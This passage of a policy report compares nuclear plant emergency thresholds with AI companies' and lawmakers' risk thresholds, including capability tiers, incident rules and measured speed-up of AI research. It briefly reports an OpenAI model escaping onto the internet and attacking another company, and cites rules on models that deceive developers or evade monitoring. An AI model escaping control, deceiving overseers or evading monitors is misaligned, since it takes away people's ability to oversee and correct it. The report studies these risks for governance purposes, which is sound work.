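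The cost test is stricter. An evacuation cost $185 a person, and the EPA was willing to spend between $120 and $2,000 to avoid each person-rem. Avoiding the same 5 rem would justify the cost only if the probability of failure were at least 2 percent at $2,000 per person-rem, or 31 percent at $120. For hospital patients, the required probability would also be higher on health grounds, because moving them is far more dangerous.

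These figures suggest that a reasonable precursor threshold will produce many evacuations that turn out to be unnecessary. They also show the risk of using a dose threshold at Three Mile Island, where staff watching only the release would have stayed at an Alert for as long as the containment held. If it had then failed, they would have gone to a General Emergency with little or no warning.

### Releases that barrier counts rate too low

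The barrier count works poorly when the fuel is outside the reactor. If a refuelling crew drops a used fuel assembly and some of its rods break, the count gives no emergency class because the reactor is cold and open. NEI applies the barrier thresholds only to events that start while the reactor is hot.

A separate precursor threshold covers mechanical damage to used fuel, but it leads only to an Alert. If radiation monitors and crew reports show that gas has escaped from the rods, the plant declares an Alert whether two or two hundred rods have broken. The plant declares a higher class because of the gas only if the dose reaches the threshold for that class.

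Suppose ventilation carries the gas outside for 30 minutes, and someone at the boundary receives 150 millirem. That is a dose rate of 300 millirem per hour, above the setpoint for a Site Area Emergency. If the dose were 1,200 millirem, the rate would be 2,400 millirem per hour and the plant would declare a General Emergency. Both cases involve the same event and the same precursor threshold, but they call for very different responses. The dose depends on how many rods broke, how long the fuel had been decaying, and how much of the iodine the water and filters removed.

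In this case, the dose threshold raises the class to the correct level, but too late to give useful notice. The monitor must stay above its setpoint for 15 minutes, and the plant may take another 15 minutes to notify the state. By then the 30-minute release is over. The higher class would still help officials find the people who were exposed and determine whether the plume left contamination on the ground.

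Leakage from the containment creates a similar problem in a hot reactor. No containment is airtight, and each plant has an allowable leak rate. After a pipe break, pressure inside the building pushes some radioactive air out through seals and valves. NEI does not count this allowable leakage as a loss or potential loss of the barrier. It also excludes other minor paths, such as a valve that stays open but leads to an enclosed system. Plants are to classify the resulting releases by dose.

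The amount of radioactive material that leaks from the containment depends on how much is in the air inside. Suppose the cladding and coolant system have both failed in two accidents, and the containment leaks at the same allowable rate in each. If the air in one containment holds 50 times as much radioactive material, people nearby receive about 50 times the dose, perhaps 1,000 millirem instead of 20. Counting failed barriers gives a Site Area Emergency in both cases, despite the difference in dose. The radiation monitor inside the containment reduces this problem, because a very high reading counts as a potential loss of the third barrier. But the monitor measures only the material available to leak, so it would not reveal a leak several times larger than expected.

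NEI says that for many of the accidents analysed in a plant's safety report, the amount of radioactivity released separates the emergency classes, rather than the number of barriers challenged. This is the main technical reason for keeping dose thresholds, even though the scheme is built largely around barriers.

### Lead time and errors

Across the three cases, thresholds set on plant conditions give more notice than dose thresholds when an accident passes through recognizable stages before a release, as the blackout does and the damage at Three Mile Island did. When a fuel assembly is dropped, the first abnormal condition is the release itself, so neither kind of threshold can give advance warning.

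Precursor thresholds should produce more false alarms, in the sense of declarations that aren't followed by a significant release. To limit them, NEI requires operators to confirm that an indication is valid, and many conditions must last 15 minutes. If an operator fixes a problem before the declaration, the condition usually doesn't count toward one. In NEI's example, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators fail to start automatically, which threatens both the cladding and the coolant system. An operator who starts them by hand in time avoids a Site Area Emergency for that condition.

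A plant must declare an emergency for some events even after they are over, such as when the automatic system fails to shut down the reactor and an operator then succeeds by hand. The danger may have lasted only seconds, but the failure of a protective system is itself a concern. A dose threshold would never detect such an event, because no radioactive material escapes.

Dose thresholds can also cause false alarms, because a projected dose can be several times too high. They are less likely than thresholds set on plant conditions to trigger an evacuation when an accident releases nothing, provided that staff base the projection on a measured release rather than an assumed one. Their more serious failure is that they warn late, because before a release they put a reactor with a melted core in the same class as an undamaged one.

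Unforeseen accidents are the hardest test for precursor thresholds, because someone has to think of each condition beforehand. Some conditions were added only after Fukushima, including the two lower pool levels and NEI's threshold for losing AC and battery power together. Each power loss alone is a Site Area Emergency, and two conditions in the same class do not add up to a higher one. Without the new threshold, a plant that had lost both would have remained in a Site Area Emergency until it met some other condition for a General Emergency.

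Barrier counts work better than lists of events when an accident is unexpected. Operators can tell that the cladding has failed without knowing why, so a barrier count covers unfamiliar causes as long as the damage follows a familiar path. A dose threshold also works when the path is unfamiliar, because a survey team at the boundary can measure the dose without knowing how the damage progressed. But measurements can still miss a plume that passes between monitoring points.

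Precursor thresholds may not be available away from a fixed plant. The EPA says it may not be feasible to set emergency action levels for a transport accident or a bomb that scatters radioactive material. Nobody knows beforehand where such an event will happen or what it will involve, so responders have to begin with rough estimates and precautionary sheltering, then take measurements.

### Why the scheme keeps both, and what that costs

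NEI calls the deliberate overlap between the two kinds of threshold "classification diversity". A plant may lose its third barrier and exceed the dose threshold within minutes, in which case the second finding does not change the emergency class. But each kind of threshold also covers events that the other would miss.

The highest applicable emergency class prevails, so a high projected dose can raise a class set by plant conditions, but a low one cannot reduce it. A plant that has lost two barriers and potentially lost the third is in a General Emergency even if the projected dose is 20 millirem. A dose assessment supersedes only a monitor's setpoint, which is an estimate of the same dose.

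This rule reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Suppose each kind of threshold misses 10 percent of the accidents that need a General Emergency and wrongly triggers one in 2 percent of lesser events. If the errors are independent, both kinds miss the same accident only 1 percent of the time. But either one can trigger a false General Emergency, so the false alarm rate rises to almost 4 percent. The trade is worth making if a missed accident is much worse than a needless evacuation, which is usually true for healthy people but less certain for hospital patients.

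A General Emergency is also hard to reverse. NEI recommends that when the condition has passed, the plant end the emergency and move to recovery without stepping down through the lower classes. By then the authorities may have begun an evacuation, which would already have caused some harm.

Using both kinds of threshold also gives plants more to maintain and staff more to check. Dose thresholds require stack monitors, weather instruments, dose software and survey teams, while plant-condition thresholds require pressure, temperature, water level and electrical indications. Plants would need many of these anyway to operate. Control room staff still have to check a long list of conditions within 15 minutes, often while trying to stop the accident, and each additional threshold is one more they could misread or overlook.

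The benefit shrinks when one cause disables both kinds of threshold. A blackout may disable both the stack monitor and the readings operators need to count barriers, so the errors in the example above would no longer be independent. The loss of control room indications is therefore itself a precursor threshold. If operators cannot determine a key quantity such as reactor power or water level for 15 minutes during a major disturbance at the plant, they declare an Alert, even if nothing else is known to be wrong.

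## How AI warning thresholds are defined at present

Nuclear plants enter an emergency class because of a dose or a plant condition. AI companies and lawmakers base their thresholds on four things: the computing power used to train a model, what it can do, the harm they expect from it, and harm that has already occurred. Most of the detailed thresholds are in voluntary frameworks that companies write for their own models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York.

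Thresholds vary partly because of a commitment made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless mitigated. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the companies could base that point on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people use a model. The only condition was that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed it.

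### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that EU law presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California and New York use 10^26 to decide which models their laws cover.

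The European and American figures each determine who has to comply in their own jurisdiction. They differ by a factor of ten, as neighbouring nuclear classes do, but they are not tiers of one scheme. Their nearest nuclear equivalent is the amount of radioactive material on a site, which helps decide how much emergency planning the site needs but doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong there.

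A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, so it is the first of the four quantities available. It is also the crudest, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. Toh and Jain would therefore use compute only as a floor and give more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

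### Model capability

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The other two cover the automation of research and AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage.

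At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain filters against dangerous requests, controls on trusted users and security against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it would extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In it, the company judged that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, with some uncertainty.

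OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two sets of thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, has three tiers for most risks. The upper two are:

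| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
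| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines these as abilities that, without further safeguards, could create a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger security and controls on deployment.

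The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies choose their own thresholds. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers based on capability, and they may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do.

Capability thresholds defined in words leave more room for dispute than a physical condition such as loss of power to an electrical bus. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet through an unknown flaw and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that the model might have to demonstrate a more severe kind of attack to qualify. The threshold's wording supports some caution about classifying the model as Critical, since a break-in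 at one company does not establish an ability to breach many well-defended systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated a later model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). By then, the company was already revising the framework that contains the thresholds, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

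### Expected harm

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from outcomes. It lists catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and then describes scenarios that could lead to them. A model is at "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios, in which case Meta stops development. It is at "high" risk if it gives significant help but not enough to enable the scenario, and Meta then withholds release until it has reduced the risk. Although the framework starts from harms, staff still have to decide a model's tier largely from what the model can do.

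California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the act close to California's law.

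These figures define which harms a company's framework must address. They resemble those in the EPA's guide but don't specify when to act, so the company must set its own thresholds for action. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and the law gives only the severity, because "foreseeable and material" does not specify how likely the harm must be.

Companies' own definitions of severe harm also differ from the law's. OpenAI uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage in its legal framework, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

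Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its first policy, in 2023, required a set list of safeguards at each capability level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this arrangement with risk reports, published every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic said it made the change because it could not specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be adequate, and because it feared that if it paused while others did not, less careful developers would set the pace.

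In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now argues for claims such as "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Like a consequence threshold, this claim concerns expected harm, but it gives the level as a word instead of a number. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and the system card gives no probability that separates the two.

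The policy still includes the capability thresholds, but with weaker consequences. If a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic must also delay development to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The rest of the policy contains plans for better safeguards and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

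### Harm that has occurred

Incident rules start from an event. They require companies to report it to a government body within these limits:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
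| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

All of these deadlines are far longer than the half hour a nuclear plant has, and most would be too long to help move people out of danger, though they give regulators time to investigate and warn other developers. Only California's 24-hour rule is clearly meant for harm that someone might still prevent.

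California's list of critical safety incidents also includes one that need not hurt anyone. A company must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Like the nuclear rule on failed automatic shutdowns, this threshold covers a precursor to harm, although the California rule is mostly about harm itself.

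### Automated AI research: a task or a speed-up

Companies define the automation of AI research in two ways. Some thresholds describe work that a model could do in place of people, and others describe how much faster AI is improving:

| Threshold | Stated as a task | Stated as a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
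| OpenAI, High | Gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automates the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost | Substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates |

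Where a threshold has both versions, either is enough.

A speed-up in research is an effect of what AI models can do, so it is a step beyond capability. It is not yet a harm, because faster research could produce better medicines as well as better weapons. The nearest equivalent in a nuclear plant is a high radiation reading inside an intact containment, which results from damaged fuel but is not yet a dose to anyone outside. A speed-up therefore falls between a precursor threshold and a consequence threshold. It shows that AI is changing the pace of research, but not what that research will lead to or whether safeguards will keep up.

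Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, the compute developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each normally triple every year, so "effective compute", which combines the two, grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a company would reach the threshold if its effective compute grew 81-fold in one year. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

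Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to be far more than twice as productive. If compute still grows threefold in the year, algorithms must improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain. Because 27 is three cubed, algorithmic progress has to run at triple speed. Suppose it depends equally on researchers' labour and the compute available for experiments, rising with the square root of each. Tripling it then takes nine times as much labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this kind of model to estimate that doubling progress initially takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour. The figure may now be about ten, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

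On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent, so a threshold set at doubled productivity would warn much earlier than one set at a doubled rate of progress. Anthropic's wording in February 2026 could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress.

Anthropic changed the definition again in July. Suppose progress without AI had slowed to half its old rate, and AI tools had brought it back to where it was. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants to detect when AI systems start rapidly improving AI, and it concedes that this has been hard to put into a usable definition.

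A task threshold needs no baseline, but testers still have to decide whether a model can do the task. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI's version has a similar weakness, because testers need a criterion for "superhuman". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

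OpenAI's speed-up threshold is also much higher than Anthropic's. On Anthropic's example baseline, doubling the normal rate of progress would multiply effective compute by 81 in a year, while progress at five times the normal rate would multiply it by about 59,000. Both companies could therefore observe the same acceleration, but only Anthropic would report crossing a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

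The doubling threshold had its first serious test in 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed what METR called an "early warning threshold". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

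The disagreement was over a very small margin. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. On the example baseline, that corresponds to growth of 76-fold a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

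No current measurement can separate those two numbers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the speed-up in progress since October 2025 at about a factor of two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold. Nuclear dose projections can be just as uncertain, but the emergency classes are tenfold apart, so many such errors don't change the class. Anthropic has a single threshold at two, and an error of a few percent near it can change whether the threshold appears to have been crossed.

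On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the assessment concerns a single model.

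The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", much as NEI's guidance covers action levels that a plant is about to meet. Expectation matters because tests of new models can show faster progress only after the research behind those models is finished. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time.

A warning based on expectation is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. A nuclear regulator can inspect the reading behind an emergency declaration, but investors have only Anthropic's conclusion.

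The threshold calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, and closer testing of the models' behaviour and safeguards, but it doesn't require an automatic halt. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, and Zinner found no separate public announcement. By contrast, a nuclear plant that declares a General Emergency already has a plan for what its neighbours should do.

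### Lower tiers and margins

None of these companies sets its lower tiers as fractions of a top tier, the way NEI sets an Alert at 1 percent of the guide. OpenAI's tiers for biological weapons differ in who gets help and what they could make, and there is no common unit for expressing one tier as a fraction of another. Meta comes closest, because it grades models by how far they help someone towards the same catastrophe, but it describes the levels of help instead of quantifying them.

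In April 2025, OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in its Preparedness Framework to concentrate on High and Critical, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. The legal framework has a bottom tier again, but it covers models that offer only minor help or little more than public sources do, so it is closer to a description of normal operation than to an Alert.

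A speed-up has a unit, so a company could set lower warning tiers as fractions of it. Anthropic has not done this for its doubling threshold, although it writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

Companies can also build in an alert margin, a gap between the result that triggers a warning and the higher level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. At the normal growth rate in Anthropic's example, developers would use up that buffer in about ten months, or in five if that rate doubled.

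Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in October 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model without stronger safeguards be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current policy has no numerical buffer for capability. Its one comparable figure is the fivefold cost allowance, which lets the staff-replacement threshold apply before AI becomes cheaper than the people it replaces.

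Without a numerical threshold, close decisions are hard for outsiders to assess. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but asked what score would have put it over.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below its critical levels. In its first framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. This interval limits how far a model can advance unnoticed between tests, but it does not determine how far below the critical level the alert should be. The EU's code requires a safety margin but lets each company choose its size.

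OpenAI's margin comes from a rule that it can treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra, announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities before it concluded that the model had them. The size of such a margin depends on the quality of the tests. Poor tests leave more doubt and should trigger the safeguards earlier, but a test that wrongly appears conclusive removes the margin.

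## Projecting harm from a measured AI capability

Engineers convert a radiation monitor's reading into a dose at the site boundary by multiplying it by a few factors, mostly physical quantities they can measure. The same kind of calculation for AI would start with a model's score on a test and end with an estimate of deaths or financial losses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk model, a map of the pathways from risk factors to harm. The paper describes current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable but encourages companies to start experimenting with thresholds based on them.

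### From a test score to expected harm

When people misuse a model, the simplest version of the calculation is:

H = N × P × L × (1 − B)

- H is the expected harm in a year.
- N is the number of serious attempts.
- P is the chance that an attempt succeeds against today's defences.
- L is the damage from each success.
- B is the share of that damage that new defences prevent.

An analyst has to calculate H twice, without and with the AI model. The difference is the harm the model adds. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year on one kind of target, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $40 million. The expected loss is $40 million a year. A new model then doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, while new defences prevent a quarter of the damage. The expected loss rises to $120 million a year, so the model adds $80 million.

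This formula does not include the test score, so someone must estimate how N, P and L change when a model scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of 40. That estimate serves the same purpose as a stack monitor's calibration factor. A technician can check a monitor against a source of known strength, but nobody can check the AI estimate this way because the size of future attacks is unknown.

The subtraction is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If a model adds only 10 percent to a $40 million loss, the added loss is $4 million, and a 10 percent error in the $40 million estimate would be just as large.

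For harm that an AI system causes by itself, N is the number of times the system tries something its developers did not intend. Suppose a company's systems carry out a million tasks a week. If one task in 10 million goes badly wrong, the company should expect a case about every ten weeks, and if one in 100,000 does, it should expect ten a week. A test with a few thousand tasks would probably show no failures at either rate.

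### Cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the easiest place to start because criminals attack often enough to leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a full chain from test scores to expected harm:

1. The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. For each scenario they estimate the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
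3. They choose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what a model can do.
4. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, estimate each part of the risk for a model with a given score.
5. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the estimates. The researchers draw many samples from it to get a range of outcomes.

They also calculate how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total, which helps show where better data would be most useful. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the two main outputs as the yearly chance of at least one successful incident and its expected impact.

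The first output can be sensitive to small changes in an attacker's chance of getting through each stage. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has five stages and an attacker without AI has a 60 percent chance of getting through each. The whole attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, it succeeds about 17 percent of the time. With ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one success rises from 55 to 84 percent.

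Suppose experts can only say that the chance with AI is between 60 and 80 percent at every stage. The whole attack could then succeed from 8 to 33 percent of the time, a fourfold range, and at the low end AI gives no help. The example also treats the stages as independent, but an attacker skilled enough to pass the first is more likely to pass the second. This is one reason to use a network that can represent that dependence.

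The researchers compared estimates from human experts and language models on the same risk model. The language models estimated that a system with a near-perfect Cybench score would be substantially less useful to attackers than the human experts did. The reason they gave was that Cybench consists only of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker looks for hidden text in a system built as a puzzle. Both groups worked from the same score, so they disagreed about what skill at puzzles implies for a real attack.

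The researchers also gave the language models two benchmarks that test similar skills, to see whether the estimates agreed. They concluded that the estimator was internally consistent. This makes noise less of a concern, but a consistent estimator can still be wrong by the same amount every time.

Better incident records would improve the estimate of risk without AI, and tests on realistic networks would reduce reliance on puzzles. The number of attackers is harder to estimate, because it depends on what criminals think they can earn and whether they expect to be caught.

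### How much models help novices

Controlled trials can directly measure one step, how much a model helps the person using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest such trial of complex biological work in a physical laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned novices to work with or without access to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The main outcome was whether the novices completed a sequence of tasks modeled on reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material.

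Access to LLMs did not raise the completion rate. But very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If 5 percent of novices can finish unaided, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 10 percent.

In exploratory analyses, LLMs seemed to make it easier for novices to start tasks and to help them get further through the protocols. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. The researchers suggest that demonstrations are better than text for learning skills such as keeping a culture sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

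*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology work done at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. These groups are small for eight benchmarks, but the study tests people using a model rather than the model alone.

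The laboratory researchers warn about two of those benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, yet people often treat a model's score as a prediction of how much the model would help a novice. The laboratory result suggests that such scores may overstate that help. A risk model that raised the chance of success based directly on a virology score would carry any overstatement into every later step.

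Trial results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory researchers tested models from mid-2025 and reported their results in February 2026. By October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a reply that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The researchers' report and Amodei's statement could both be accurate, because he may be describing stronger models or different tasks.

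A bigger trial on current models would narrow the estimate of how much they help someone make a weapon, but it wouldn't show how many people will try. Two experts could agree on everything a trial measures and still give estimates of expected deaths that differ tenfold, because one expects a serious attempt every ten years and the other every hundred.

The probabilities involved are also too small to observe. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its model's help. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event is rarer than that, researchers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. US aviation regulators set a far stricter limit, one in a billion per flight-hour, on failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely. But engineers can estimate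 that risk from the failure rates of parts, and airlines log millions of flight-hours. Raman and colleagues warn that for new kinds of catastrophe, a risk estimate may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line.

### Turning research ability into a speed-up

Projecting harm from the automation of AI research takes an extra step. Analysts first have to estimate how much models' capabilities would speed up AI progress, and then how much harm the faster progress would cause. So far they have put numbers mainly on the speedup.

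The most detailed attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

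METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If it used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, and that is METR's central estimate. These are the main published figures, with two from Anthropic's own system cards and a forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Mowshowitz collected:

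| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| METR's index estimate, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's index estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

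The result depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz thinks that including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it hard to argue that one strong release caused a single jump while the underlying rate stayed the same. Someone could still argue this if only public models were included. Bot Mutiny suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

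A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so a range of 1.1 to 2.9 means the added speed could be anywhere from 10 to 190 percent. The uncertainty is therefore larger than it looks when the range is compared with the errors in a dose projection.

The range of speed-ups, from 1.3-fold to threefold, widens further when converted into the labour needed to produce them. If doubling progress takes nine times as much labour, then under the same assumptions a 1.3-fold speed-up takes about 2.6 times as much and a threefold speed-up takes 25 times as much. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were close to either end of the range, and the two ends imply a tenfold difference in how much work AI is doing.

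METR also had to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, so researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

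The wording of an estimate can matter as much as the number. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds based on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. A threshold based on estimated speed gives a company the same incentive, although this episode doesn't show that Anthropic acted on it.

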